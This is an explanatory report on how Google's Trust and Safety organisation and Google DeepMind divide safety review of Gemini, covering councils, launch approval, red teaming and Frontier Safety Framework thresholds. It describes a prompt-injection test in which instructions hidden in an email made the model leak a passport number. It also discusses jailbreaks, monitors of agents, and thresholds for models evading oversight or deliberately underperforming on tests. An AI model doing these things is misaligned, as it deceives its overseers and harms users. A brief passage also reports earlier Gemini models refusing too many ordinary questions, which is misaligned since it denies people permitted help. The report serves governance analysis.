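# How Google Trust and Safety and Google DeepMind divide responsibility for the safety of Gemini

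## The bodies involved and what each one does

Gemini is Google's family of general-purpose AI models. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, trains them, and many Google products use them. Google DeepMind, which has its own review councils and safety researchers, shares most of the responsibility for the models' safety with Trust and Safety, a central Google organisation that deals with harmful content and abuse across the company's services. Most of what outsiders know about the split comes from Google's reports, memos and job adverts, and the rest from press accounts of staff moves.

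The split depends on the difference between a model and a product. A model is the trained system that turns a prompt into an answer. A product is what a person opens, such as the Gemini app, AI Mode in Google Search, or the agent in the Chrome browser that does tasks on websites. One Gemini model can run in all of them. Google's *Progress Report* (2026), the company's latest annual account of its responsible AI work, describes safeguards at both levels. Some are added to the model through further training, so every product that uses the model starts with them. Others are "out-of-model mitigations", such as filters that block an answer or instructions that steer it, which a product may or may not have.

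Some of the Chrome agent's safeguards sit outside the main Gemini model. A separate AI model vetoes any proposed action that does not match what the user asked for, and the user must confirm payments, social media posts and the use of passwords. These safeguards do not carry over when the same Gemini model is used outside Chrome. Testing the model alone therefore cannot establish whether a product is safe, and a model that has caused no problems in one product may still have a weakness that appears in another. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, while Google reviews applications through other channels.

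### Trust and Safety

Laurie Richardson, a Google vice president, leads Trust and Safety. She signed the forewords to the 2026 report and the previous year's report, which Google (2025) published in February 2025.

Much of the organisation's work has little to do with Gemini. In a keynote at Google's Responsible AI Summit in Paris, Richardson cited counterfeit goods on sale online and Russian disinformation about the invasion of Ukraine. Her teams were trying out language models to build detectors for new kinds of abuse in days instead of weeks or months, and to pass the findings to enforcement staff. For generative AI, she said the teams test and "red-team" products before release, which means deliberately attacking them to find out how they fail. They test for "dangerous capabilities" as well as safety, neutrality and fairness. Capabilities are properties of a model, so on her account Trust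 and Safety was already examining the underlying models as well as the products.

Who writes the rules is harder to establish. Google has content safety policies, which limit what Gemini may produce, and a Prohibited Use Policy, which limits what people may do with its generative AI. Together they cover areas such as child safety, dangerous content, sexual content and medical information. The 2026 report identifies their author only as "we", with help from internal and external experts. Trust and Safety is the most likely author, given its enforcement role and Richardson's foreword, but this is an inference.

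The same problem affects Google's two best-known testing groups. The Content Adversarial Red Team, or CART, completed more than 350 exercises in 2025, covering text, audio, images, video and AI agents. Its specialists manually try what a malicious user might, without a fixed script, and automated attacks supplement their work. Google formed the newer Novel AI Testing team to evaluate systems that older tests fit badly, such as advanced agents and Personal Intelligence, a feature that lets Gemini draw on a user's own data.

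CART is probably part of Trust and Safety. The newer team is somewhat less likely to be, and membership is unconfirmed for both. Google calls both of them "our" teams in the report's pages on testing but assigns neither to a parent organisation. The evidence for Trust and Safety is that its head introduces the report and that Google's chief executive told staff in 2024 that the company was putting more money into AI testing there. But "our" may well include Google DeepMind, because Helen King, who was its Vice President of Responsibility, co-wrote the accompanying blog post, *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026).

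Trust and Safety also has a senior management post devoted entirely to Google DeepMind. Google's job advert for the post, *Director, Trust and Safety, Trusted Experiences, DeepMind*, was online in August 2026. The role involved setting strategy, leading a "large global team" and working with engineers and product managers on AI safety issues. The advert is thin evidence of what the team does from day to day.

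### The councils

Google DeepMind has two standing safety councils, and a third body with a confusingly similar name sits far above them.

The Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC) is Google DeepMind's general review group. According to the laboratory's web page *Responsibility & Safety*, the council evaluates research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles, the rules for developing and using AI that the company adopted in 2018 and revised in 2025. It also advises research and product teams on the work with the highest impact. On 4 September 2026, the page listed Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King as co-chairs. In a post about its partnership with the UK's AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind (2025) added that the council monitors emerging risk and reviews ethics and safety assessments, which suggests that other people write them.

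The AGI Safety Council has a narrower focus on extreme risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for a future system that could match people at most intellectual work. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and its Chief AGI Scientist, leads the council, which works closely with the RSC. In April 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) listed the council's tasks as analysing AGI risk and best practice and "making recommendations on safety measures".

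On these pages, Google DeepMind says that the RSC evaluates and advises, and that the AGI Safety Council analyses and recommends. It does not say that either can approve or block a Gemini release. They may have this power in practice, since a chief operating officer's advice is hard to ignore.

The AGI Futures Council belongs to the parent company's top level. Its members come from Google's senior management and the board of Alphabet, which owns Google, and it gives that same board and management its views on the long-term opportunities and risks of AGI. Google lists among its topics technical safety and security, the spread of AGI's benefits, "scientific moonshots" and international standards. The company presents it as a complement to the forums that review particular launches, so nothing suggests that a Gemini model passes through it on the way to release. It differs from Legg's council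 in both membership and audience: Legg's group works inside the laboratory on safety measures, and the Futures Council advises the directors on where the whole enterprise is heading. (The Google Trust and Compliance Council, which appears in version 2.0 of the company's Frontier Safety Framework, is a separate body again.)

### The technical safety teams

Research and engineering teams, rather than these councils, run experiments at Google DeepMind. The best documented is the AGI Safety and Alignment Team, which Rohin Shah heads. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) calls it the laboratory's main group "working directly on technical approaches to existential risk from AI systems", meaning risk to the survival or long-term future of humanity.

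In 2024 the team had two halves, AGI Alignment and Frontier Safety (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*). AGI Alignment included mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internals produce its answers, and scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise systems whose work people cannot easily check. Frontier Safety dealt with dangerous capabilities in the most advanced models. A more recent outside list, Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind*, divides the team more finely, with separate groups for risk assessment (evaluations, threat models and the Frontier Safety Framework), mitigations, and loss of control.

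The mitigations entry gives refusal training, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model out of its safeguards) and banning accounts as examples. Refusal training changes the model, but banning an account is enforcement against a user, which one would expect Trust and Safety to handle. The list is terse and comes from a third party, so it may mean only that researchers build the tools others use to ban people. If the list is right, though, DeepMind has some role even in account bans, the most product-like of these tasks.

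These teams seem to be working increasingly on Gemini itself rather than on AI safety in general. Shah and Farquhar write that the team now focuses "more on landing things in production", although their highlights still include work aimed at the wider field, such as norms for the use of chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. In another job advert, Google DeepMind placed a Frontier Safety Mitigation team inside a larger Gemini Safety team. The mitigation team's task was to build defences for frontier models and help meet the Framework's commitments. The adverts and summaries do not give the full organisational structure, and it is unclear how the Gemini Safety team and Shah's team fit together.

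They study models, test them and build safeguards, but it is fairly clear that they are not review boards, since somebody else weighs the results. Shah told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in December 2025 that getting safety measures implemented amid the competing constraints of an AI company was harder than working out which ones to take. This suggests that he has to persuade colleagues and probably can't simply withhold approval.

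### How the arrangement arose

At the start of 2024, a separate Google team called Responsible Innovation, or RESIN, checked projects against the company's AI Principles. It sat in the compliance office of global affairs, the division that also handles lobbying and public policy. RESIN carried out more than 500 reviews in 2023, including reviews of Bard, the chatbot that Google later renamed Gemini. In January 2024 its founder, Jen Gennai, suddenly left the post, according to OODA Loop, citing Wired, and Google restructured the team. Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* reports that 90 per cent of the staff moved to Trust and Safety, which was also part of global affairs, so most of the reviewers stayed in the same division. A Google spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but declined to explain how.

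In a memo to staff that April, *Building for our AI future*, Sundar Pichai gathered all the teams that build models into Google DeepMind, which would give product divisions a single point of access to the models. He divided the responsibility staff to match. Those in Google Research moved to Google DeepMind, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled", and others had recently gone to Trust and Safety, where the company was expanding its AI testing. Pichai promised "clearer responsibility and accountability at every level". The organisation chart came closest to the technical distinction at this point, with the laboratory holding the models and the people who studied their risks, the product divisions holding the products, and Trust and Safety testing and policing what reached the public.

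That arrangement lasted six months, until Pichai moved the team behind the Gemini app into Google DeepMind in October 2024. His stated reasons, in *The AI opportunity* (Pichai, 2024), were better feedback between app and model, faster deployment of new models, and more efficient post-training, the stage at which developers shape a trained model's behaviour. He did not discuss safety review. But the laboratory now owned a mass-market consumer product, and the people responsible for the model and for its most direct use reported to the same chief executive, Demis Hassabis.

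Later changes integrated Google DeepMind more closely into Google. In June 2025, Semafor reported that Pichai had made Koray Kavukcuoglu Google's Chief AI Architect, formalising his work with product leaders to build the models into new products, and that Kavukcuoglu would move from London to the Californian headquarters. On 5 August 2026, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Kavukcuoglu would lead Google DeepMind, overseeing Gemini models, frontier research and the Gemini app, while Hassabis became Chair. Three engineers who spoke anonymously to Fortune (2026) saw a loss of independence, and one called it a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". The engineers were not neutral, but their view is consistent with the choice of Kavukcuoglu, whose previous job was to get models into Google's products.

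The change most relevant to safety came weeks later. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that Google planned to move an AI responsibility team of roughly 90 people from Google DeepMind to global affairs in early September. The Wall Street Journal first reported the story, based on an internal email and message-board posts. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, the team's duties included testing models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studying the psychological effects of chatbots. Some members feared losing their independence and their access to the Gemini developers' work. A few asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in DeepMind, and Google refused. The company replied that "bringing our AI responsibility teams closer together" would strengthen their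 influence on the safety of models and products.

Both accounts date from before the move, so the fears are predictions. Working outside the laboratory gives testers more independence from the people whose model they test, which is normally an advantage, but less from the company's lobbyists, who now share their division. The testers also have to ask for access that colleagues in the laboratory could take for granted. If Trust and Safety is still in global affairs, where Digital Watch placed it in 2024, Google's reply makes organisational sense, because the move would put the two responsibility groups side by side. The move also reverses the reasoning of Pichai's April 2024 memo, which aimed to keep responsibility work close to the model builders.

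The move also leaves the RSC's position uncertain. King's title suggests that she led the departing team, and Google DeepMind's website still listed her as RSC co-chair in the week of the transfer. She may have remained co-chair after leaving the laboratory, or the page may have been out of date.

By the autumn of 2026, whether a safety question concerns the model or the product no longer determines which organisation has to answer it. The Gemini app and its model both belong to Google DeepMind. The Chrome agent uses a model from Google DeepMind and a browser from Platforms and Devices, a division that Pichai created in April 2024. Whether Gemini could help someone build a biological weapon is clearly a question about the model, but testing it may fall to staff in global affairs, to the risk assessors who stayed at Google DeepMind, or to both.

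## How a Gemini model and its products are reviewed before and after launch

Google tests a Gemini model while building it, has people outside the development team test it again, and then decides whether to release it. Products that use the model go through separate reviews, and monitoring continues after launch. Google describes parts of this process in its annual reports, the papers that accompany its models, and its answers to the OECD. All these accounts predate the transfer of the AI responsibility team that DIGITIMES reported in August 2026, so some of the people involved may now work in a different division.

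### Policies and development tests

Gemini's content policies cover six kinds of output: child sexual abuse material, hate speech, dangerous content such as encouragement of suicide, harassment, sexually explicit material, and medical advice that contradicts scientific consensus. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), a short public summary of the model and its tests, applies the Prohibited Use Policy to developers too. They may not, for example, build Gemini into systems that spread misinformation or compromise other people's security. Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) states that the Gemini app also has its own guidelines.

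Developers turn the content policies into automated tests and run them repeatedly during development. Google's *Gemini 2.5*, the June 2025 technical report on the generation before Gemini 3, gives the fullest account. Google filters the training data, trains the model on improved answers to hostile prompts, and then uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good responses. The rewards come partly from human preferences and partly from a second AI model that grades answers against a written rubric. Developers also test whether the model refuses harmless requests. The Gemini 2.0 models were safer than their predecessors but refused too many ordinary questions.

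Google also uses other Gemini models to attack the one under development. The attackers write prompts, other Gemini models judge whether the replies break a policy, and the attackers use the scores to improve. This can produce thousands of informative failures an hour. In these tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a violation rate of 24.3 per cent on dangerous content, compared with 43.5 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Pro. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use because the prompts are designed to cause failures. Gemini judges may also miss the same problems as the model they are judging, so there is good reason to have people attack it as well.

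A bad test score does not necessarily stop a release. Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the policies slightly more often than 1.5 Pro when prompts included images, but staff read the flagged answers and judged nearly all to be false alarms or "not egregious". In a security test, attackers hid instructions in an email to make the model leak a user's passport number. The most effective of three methods worked on 2.5 Pro in 63.8 per cent of 500 simulated scenarios, even after Google trained the model to resist such attacks. Releasing a model this vulnerable to attack makes sense only if products that let Gemini read email add their own protections.

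### Assurance evaluations and red teaming

After training ends, a group outside the development team runs what Google calls assurance evaluations, which inform the release decision. The group gives the developers only its broad findings and withholds its prompts to prevent overfitting. Developers who knew the prompts could train the model to handle them well without making it safer in general.

These evaluations cover the content policies, unfair bias, and risks specific to images, audio or video. For child safety, expert teams set thresholds that a model must meet before launch. Google does not publish these thresholds, and it mentions no equivalent ones for hate speech or harassment in its Gemini reports and model cards. It also reports most assurance results in words because, it says, changes to the prompt sets make strict comparisons between model families difficult. That is a fair technical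 point, but outsiders cannot check results reported this way.

Google reports the findings to the RSC, Google DeepMind's review council, as part of the model's release review. It also makes them available to the teams deploying the model, who can use them to decide on protections such as safety filters. This is one of the few documented points at which the people responsible for a product receive information about a model.

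Google does not identify the group that runs the tests. It may have been Trust and Safety, but the responsibility team, which Google has since moved to global affairs, seems more likely because the results go to the laboratory's own council. Either way, Google describes the group as separate from the model's developers, but everyone involved works for Google.

Evaluations mostly check for known risks, while red teaming also looks for unknown ones, according to Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), its April 2025 answers to the OECD. The Content Adversarial Red Team ran more than 350 exercises in 2025, but Google does not say how many found a serious problem or changed a launch. A separate AI Red Team simulates hackers, using intelligence about real attackers.

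AI agents need a different kind of test because they act on websites as well as answering questions. Google has built a sandbox that imitates online services, where an agent can encounter attacks without putting the public web at risk. In February 2026, Google was also adding "Buddy Agents", automated monitors that record what the tested agent does and check its compliance as it works.

Independent groups test only some models. Google generally sends them the most capable ones with the largest jumps in ability, so as of June 2025 they had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro but not the smaller Flash models. Google paid the groups for their time and gave them several weeks with 2.5 Pro. They chose their own methods and could turn safety filters down or off, but could not inspect the model's internals. Google DeepMind's own experts then rated the severity of the findings, which it passed to modelling and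 product policy teams, both its own and others across Alphabet.

### Who approves a model release

Google's February 2026 report describes separate launch routes for models and applications. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum "approves model releases". Applications go through "launch infrastructure", central expert risk reviews, and various application forums. This is the clearest statement in Google's reports of who approves a Gemini model, and it is hard to reconcile with what Google wrote a year earlier.

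In February 2025, Google wrote that executives with expertise in responsible AI weighed the evidence "before making a launch decision", but did not name a committee. Two months later, Google told the OECD that the RSC was Google DeepMind's "governance body". It said the council reviewed early ethics and safety assessments, gave feedback during development, and later examined the assurance results, and that its "decisions inform releases". The June technical report has nearly the same passage, except that the RSC "informs release decisions". This wording no longer states that the council makes decisions itself, so it may only advise those who do.

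The two bodies most likely work side by side, with the RSC reviewing the evidence and the Launch Review forum giving approval, since "inform" would be an unlikely word for the role of a body with the final say. Google also kept the RSC after Gemini 3 came out. In December 2025 Google DeepMind described the RSC as still reviewing assessments and also implementing technical and policy mitigations, and in September 2026 Google DeepMind's website listed the RSC's co-chairs. The forum therefore probably did not replace the RSC entirely.

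However, the forum may have taken over one of the RSC's jobs. In its OECD answer, Google gives the RSC as an example of a system that includes "leadership reviews", the term it also uses for the reviews in which executives make launch decisions. If the term means the same thing in both places, the RSC or some of its senior members approved models in 2025 and the forum does so now. Or the forum may have existed all along without Google mentioning it. There is less reason to think the forum sits under the RSC, because the 2026 report's passage on governance forums doesn't mention the RSC.

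It is unknown whether Trust and Safety has a vote. Google describes the forum as Google DeepMind's, which suggests that the laboratory's managers control it, and Trust and Safety could supply test results or attend meetings without voting. Trust and Safety probably has a larger role in product reviews, because a central organisation is the obvious one to run "centralized expert risk reviews" and most of Google's former Responsible Innovation reviewers moved there in 2024.

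The Gemini 2.5 technical report names the RSC but no approving body. The Gemini 3 Pro card lists "Ethics & Safety Reviews" before release without identifying the reviewers, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) refers readers to the earlier card for its approach to evaluation. None of the three documents states who approved the model, on what date, whether Trust and Safety could have stopped it, or whether the reviewers have ever turned a model down.

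### Product reviews and monitoring

Requirements for applications depend on what the product does and who will use it, so two products that use the same approved model can face quite different reviews. Google requires an application that generates audiovisual content to include a reliable way of marking the content's origin, such as SynthID, the company's invisible watermark. A product open to children may need parental supervision and age-appropriate content. Before launch, testers check whether the application follows the policies that apply to it, and their results inform the decision on whether to launch.

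Google often releases products in stages. Its own staff try a product first, then invited outside testers, then a small share of users, and the company expands access country by country and language by language. If earlier tests missed a fault, it reaches far fewer people at each stage than it would in a worldwide launch.

The Gemini app should go through the product reviews because it is an application, but it belongs to Google DeepMind, which also runs the forum that approves the models. Google's reports do not make clear whether Google DeepMind reviews its own app or people elsewhere in the company do.

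After launch, Google repeats earlier tests to see whether an application still follows its policies. It also checks whether a known problem in one application has appeared in others, which is sensible because so many share a model. Staff and automated systems look for problems in user feedback, usage logs, social media and reports from trusted partners. In the 2026 report, Google mentions detecting misuse only in its "consumer products", so it is unclear how closely it monitors companies that use Gemini through its cloud services. Google told the OECD that its teams can quickly block content flagged as illegal, but did not say who could order a whole model to be withdrawn.

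### The Gemini 3 launch

Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and later said it had put the model through its most comprehensive set of safety evaluations to date. The model card lists automated and human tests during development, red teaming by people and machines, the ethics and safety reviews, and testing under the Frontier Safety Framework, the company's protocol for severe risks. The same six content policies applied to the model.

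The published results are mixed. In Google DeepMind's automated tests, the rate of policy violations was 10.4 percentage points lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's for text conversations, but 3.1 points higher for prompts with images and 0.2 points higher in the multilingual test. Google again judged the failures not egregious. Human red teamers from outside the development team looked for problems beyond the strict policies and found no egregious concerns. The model also met the child safety thresholds. The main remaining risks Google named were jailbreaks, which it called an unsolved research problem, and a possible decline in the model's behaviour over long conversations.

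The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had early access to the model, and Google obtained assessments from Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode. The card names none of them. A critic on the Substack newsletter thezvi complained that readers could not judge whether anonymous testers were reputable. Google DeepMind named the three companies in a post that December, which partly answers the complaint, but the 2026 progress report still does not identify which tester examined which risk.

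Google released Gemini 3 Pro before Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons at greater length. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, Google was still running safety tests on Deep Think at the time. The Pro model card now covers Deep Think and reports safety results consistent with the original assessment, presumably because Google updated it after the tests. This is modest evidence that safety testing can delay a release, although Deep Think may have needed more development time anyway.

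Three main documents describe the launch: the model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which covers severe risks, and the case study in the 2026 progress report. The card lists six places where people could use the model, including the Gemini app, AI Mode in Search and Google's cloud platform. It mentions "product-level mitigations such as safety filtering" but does not specify which filters each one had or who reviewed them.

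Google DeepMind publishes less documentation for updated models. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, released three months later, it published new results from automated evaluations, red teaming and frontier tests, but referred readers to the older model card for policies, risks and mitigations. It probably reviewed the new model before release too, but the new card does not confirm this.

### The Gemini 2.5 Pro model card dispute

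Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as a "preview" in late March 2025 without publishing a model card. *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported on 9 April that this appeared to break three promises. At the White House in July 2023, Google agreed to publish safety reports for all major public releases of models more powerful than the existing state of the art. It made similar commitments under a G7 code of conduct that October and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune on 2 April 2025 that the laboratory had completed its assurance evaluations before release and that the documents were "forthcoming".

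Google published a six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after the launch. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager" and saw signs of a "race to the bottom". He suggested that Google might not have finished its safety tests, or might have adopted a policy of withholding results until a model reached all users (Kahn and Nolan, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, 17 April 2025). Google said it was "inaccurate" to suggest that it had broken its commitments. It said it would publish a fuller technical report with the final version, and would publish such reports "once per model family".

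The longer report followed in late June, but the dispute continued. Nolan (2025) reported on 29 August, in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, that 60 UK lawmakers had signed an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI. The lawmakers accused the company of failing to honour the Seoul commitments and criticised the first card for lacking detail on outside testing. They asked Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model, to publish safety reports on a set timetable, and to name its outside testers and say when they tested. Google DeepMind replied that it was meeting its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute and other third parties had tested Gemini 2.5.

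Bankston's first explanation looks partly right. Nothing published contradicts Google's statement that the internal assurance evaluations came first. But according to the technical report, the external groups tested a version labelled "Preview 05-06", not the final one. If the label is a date, as it seems to be, the outside testing that Google documented began about six weeks after the public got access. Google's August reply gives no dates, so it is unclear whether the UK institute tested the model before the March release.

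The critics have the better case on safety reporting, because Google did not treat the preview as a release for that purpose even though it had given people access. People could already use the model through two Google services, and the company said it was making it widely available to American college students. Someone looking for dangerous help does not need to wait for the final version. The White House pledge, as Nolan and Kahn quote and describe it, applied to major public releases and made no exception for previews. Google could reasonably argue that a preview is a safety measure, since a limited release can expose problems before a full one, and it did restrict what users could do with the preview.

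Google did better with Gemini 3 Pro, publishing the model card and safety results alongside the public release, as thezvi acknowledged. But the card gives no dates for the tests, so readers cannot tell which ones Google finished before the release.

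## Who decides under the Frontier Safety Framework

The Frontier Safety Framework adds conditions to the ordinary launch review for severe risks, such as a model helping someone carry out a biological attack. Google's wider responsibility practices cover smaller-scale harms, such as hate speech and bad medical advice. In February 2025, Google partly identified who can stop a release under the Framework, but it has since become less specific.

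### The five steps

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), published that April, divides the work into five steps, starting with risk identification. Google decides which dangers could be significant or severe and writes scenarios for how each might happen. It currently tracks four areas:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, in which a model systematically changes people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations
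- machine learning research and misalignment, which covers models that speed up AI development or undermine human control.

The inherent risk assessment comes next and measures how dangerous the model would be without safeguards. Testers give the model extra tools and computing power, since users will build on it too, and compare its abilities with fixed thresholds. A Critical Capability Level (CCL) is the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a particular route. A Tracked Capability Level (TCL) marks a risk of significant but not severe harm. Google also sets an "alert threshold" slightly below each CCL, as a warning that a model may reach the CCL before the next full assessment.

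The third step is mitigation. Security measures protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, from theft or tampering. Deployment measures, such as refusal training, monitoring and user verification, make the model's dangerous abilities harder to use. Google then assesses the risk that remains with these safeguards in place and decides whether it is acceptable.

If the assessment finds that a model has reached no TCL or CCL, Google deems its risk acceptable under the Framework, and nobody has to make a separate decision about residual risk. The people who run and interpret the tests therefore strongly influence whether a senior body reviews the model's residual risk. They may include the risk assessors in Rohin Shah's team and the CBRN testers whom Google planned to move to global affairs in September 2026.

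Google acknowledges that the tests also require a good deal of judgement. For Gemini 3 Pro's CBRN assessment, Google DeepMind built its scenarios from public literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own experts' views, and called the resulting estimates of harm "highly uncertain".

### What a threshold changes

A model would reach the CBRN TCL if, for example, it could help a group with modest resources carry out a chemical attack likely to cause significant but not severe harm. Google would then have to develop safeguards and assess the residual risk, and "the appropriate governance function" would have to find that risk acceptable before Google released the model outside the company.

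If the expected harm were severe, the model would have reached the CCL, and Google would also need a safety case. This is a written argument, which others can assess, that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. It might draw on how often the model refuses dangerous requests, how well it resists jailbreaks, how many people will have access, and how often people have attempted this kind of misuse. If the safety case changes materially after launch, it goes back to the governance function.

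A CCL also has a recommended security level, based on a scale from the research organisation RAND. For the misuse risks, Google recommends "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. It recommends level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress, and level 4 for one that could replace any of Google's teams working on AI capabilities at a similar cost. Google can also accept a different level if it judges that level adequate, for example because it matches the security other developers apply to similar models.

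Google reasons about misuse safeguards in a similar way. If another company's public model is just as capable but has weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk. This makes sense for a single release, because an attacker could use the other model instead. But if every developer reasoned this way, the least careful one would lower the standard for the rest.

For misuse, the governance function reviews only external deployments. For research and misalignment risks, it also reviews high-risk uses inside Google, since a model could undermine its operators' control without being released to the public. A model reaches the relevant TCL, which concerns stealth and situational awareness, when it understands its circumstances and evades basic oversight well enough that Google "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control. Google must then reassess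 the misalignment risk periodically and, if it finds the risk from internal use unacceptable, add safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

### Who approves, version by version

Google has published four versions of the Framework since May 2024.

| Version | Approving bodies named | Deployments subject to review |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | None | Deployment, with no stage specified |
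| 2.0 (February 2025) | Three councils, as examples, for response plans | General availability |
| 3.0 (September 2025) | No governance section | External, plus large-scale internal for research risks |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | None | External, plus high-risk internal for research and misalignment risks |

*Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* was exploratory, and Google DeepMind was still working out how to put it into practice. The framework's acknowledgements list Helen King of the RSC and Shane Legg of the AGI Safety Council among the leaders of the work, so people who helped create the rules have also run the bodies that might apply them.

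Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) names those councils. When a model reached an alert threshold, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" would review and approve Google's plan for responding to the risk. The examples were the AGI Safety Council, the RSC "and/or" the Google Trust and Compliance Council, so any one of them could approve a plan, or all three together, or another body.

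It also applied only to response plans. Before general release of a model that had reached a misuse CCL, an "appropriate corporate governance body" had to find the safety case adequate. Even the most specific version of the Framework did not name that body, though the same councils may well have done both jobs.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) has no governance section. Version 3.1 restored the section as a single paragraph, where Google says that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization" and that there are legal, compliance and safety reviews with procedures for escalation. The paragraph does not name any council, forum or executive.

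Besides removing the names, Google no longer says in version 3.1 that anyone must approve a response plan, although it still describes how it forms one. It also no longer lists periodic review of how it implements the Framework as a task of the AGI Safety Council. Unnamed "corporate governance bodies" now review Google's assessment of its own compliance at least once a year.

The provision for pausing work has also weakened. In version 1.0, Google wrote that if safeguards were not ready in time, it "would put on hold" deployment or development, or add protocols such as more precise tests. Under version 2.0, a response plan "may involve" a hold. Version 3.1 has no explicit provision for pausing development, although its security conditions apply to both further development and release.

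For an ordinary public release, the governance function is most likely the Launch Review forum, which Google says approves model releases, since it would be awkward for a second body to have the final say over the same releases. Using a model inside Google is not a release, however, so someone else may decide on high-risk internal uses. The wording also changed from "body" to "function", which could include a department or a single executive.

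Google seems to have kept version 3.1 in force. Google DeepMind's web page listed it as the latest version in July 2026, and Google's October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon still uses TCLs, which Google introduced in 3.1.

### The Trust and Compliance Council

The best available description of the Trust and Compliance Council, whose name suggests that it belongs to Trust and Safety, comes from an antitrust dispute. Shareholders sued the directors and officers of Alphabet, Google's parent company, over alleged monopolistic practices. In the settlement, Alphabet (2025) agreed to maintain the council for at least four years after the court's final approval. Bloomberg Government's *Alphabet Investor Suit Ends After $500 Million Deal for Reforms* (2025) reported that a judge entered final judgment that October and that the court would keep jurisdiction over enforcement.

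Under the settlement, the council includes several senior vice presidents who report directly to Google's chief executive, and it meets at least quarterly. It helps a committee of Alphabet's board oversee Google's compliance, discusses risks rated high or critical, and advises on priorities and resources. A steering committee of vice presidents from across the company meets at least six times a year and refers matters to the council.

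The settlement does not mention Trust and Safety in describing the council's membership and duties. The closest link is through global affairs, which must supply specialists to the company's compliance function. According to Digital Watch, global affairs included Trust and Safety in 2024. Laurie Richardson could sit on the steering committee because she is a vice president, but her rank doesn't show that she does. The shared word "trust" is not evidence that her organisation had a say in approving response plans.

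The council plausibly hears about unusually serious cases, which would explain why Google listed it alongside two councils that specialise in AI. It probably doesn't make routine decisions about Gemini. The settlement describes it as a forum that discusses and recommends, and quarterly meetings would poorly suit a company that releases models every few months, though the council could hold extra ones.

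### When a review has to happen

A strict approval process does little good if people can use the model before approval begins. Version 2.0 required approval of the safety case before "general availability", which can be read to exclude a public preview. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as a public preview while that version was in force. On that reading, the public could have used a model that had reached a CCL before anyone approved its safety case.

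Google closed most of this gap in version 3.0 by moving the review to external deployment. In version 3.1 it defined external deployment as a release to anyone outside Google, which clearly includes a preview. But for small private releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, Google may skip the full capability assessment if the governance function decides that the risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a threshold.

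Version 3.1 also changed which internal deployments the framework covers, from "large scale" deployment of models that had reached a research CCL to "high-risk" deployment, such as using a model to build security infrastructure or automate AI research. This is a better test of danger, because a few engineers using a model with access to security systems could do more damage than thousands of employees using one to draft emails. But it is harder for outsiders to check, because Google decides which uses are high-risk.

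Version 3.1 is looser than version 3.0 about when Google reassesses an updated model. Under version 3.0, Google would reassess a model if it had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. Under version 3.1, Google would do so only if it also believes that the improvement could undermine its reasons for considering the model's risk acceptable. Staff therefore don't have to repeat a long assessment because a model has become better at, say, translation, but Google has to form a view of the risk before deciding whether to examine it fully.

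### Gemini 4 Argon

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) applies this scheme to a recent model. Google assessed Argon against the CCLs for CBRN, cyber and harmful manipulation, and against the CBRN TCL. Independent external testers also assessed the model in all three areas. For CBRN, Google considered whether the model might recognise a test and deliberately underperform, because wrongly concluding that it had not reached a level would end the process early. Google then tested the safeguards against cyber and CBRN misuse, including their resistance to jailbreaks.

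The report groups research and misalignment risks under "Loss of Control". Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", and that some parts of the research were becoming automated while humans remained involved. Argon therefore seems to have reached neither of the research CCLs, which require a substantial acceleration of AI progress or the full automation of a research team's work.

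The acceleration threshold has shifted from what a model could do to what it has done. In version 1.0 it covered a model that "could" significantly accelerate research, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. Version 2.0 covered a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. Version 3.1 requires that the model has already been used to accelerate AI development, and gives no numerical example. Measuring what has happened inside Google is more reliable than guessing from test scores, but a model can now reach the threshold only after the acceleration has begun. The alert threshold is meant to give earlier warning.

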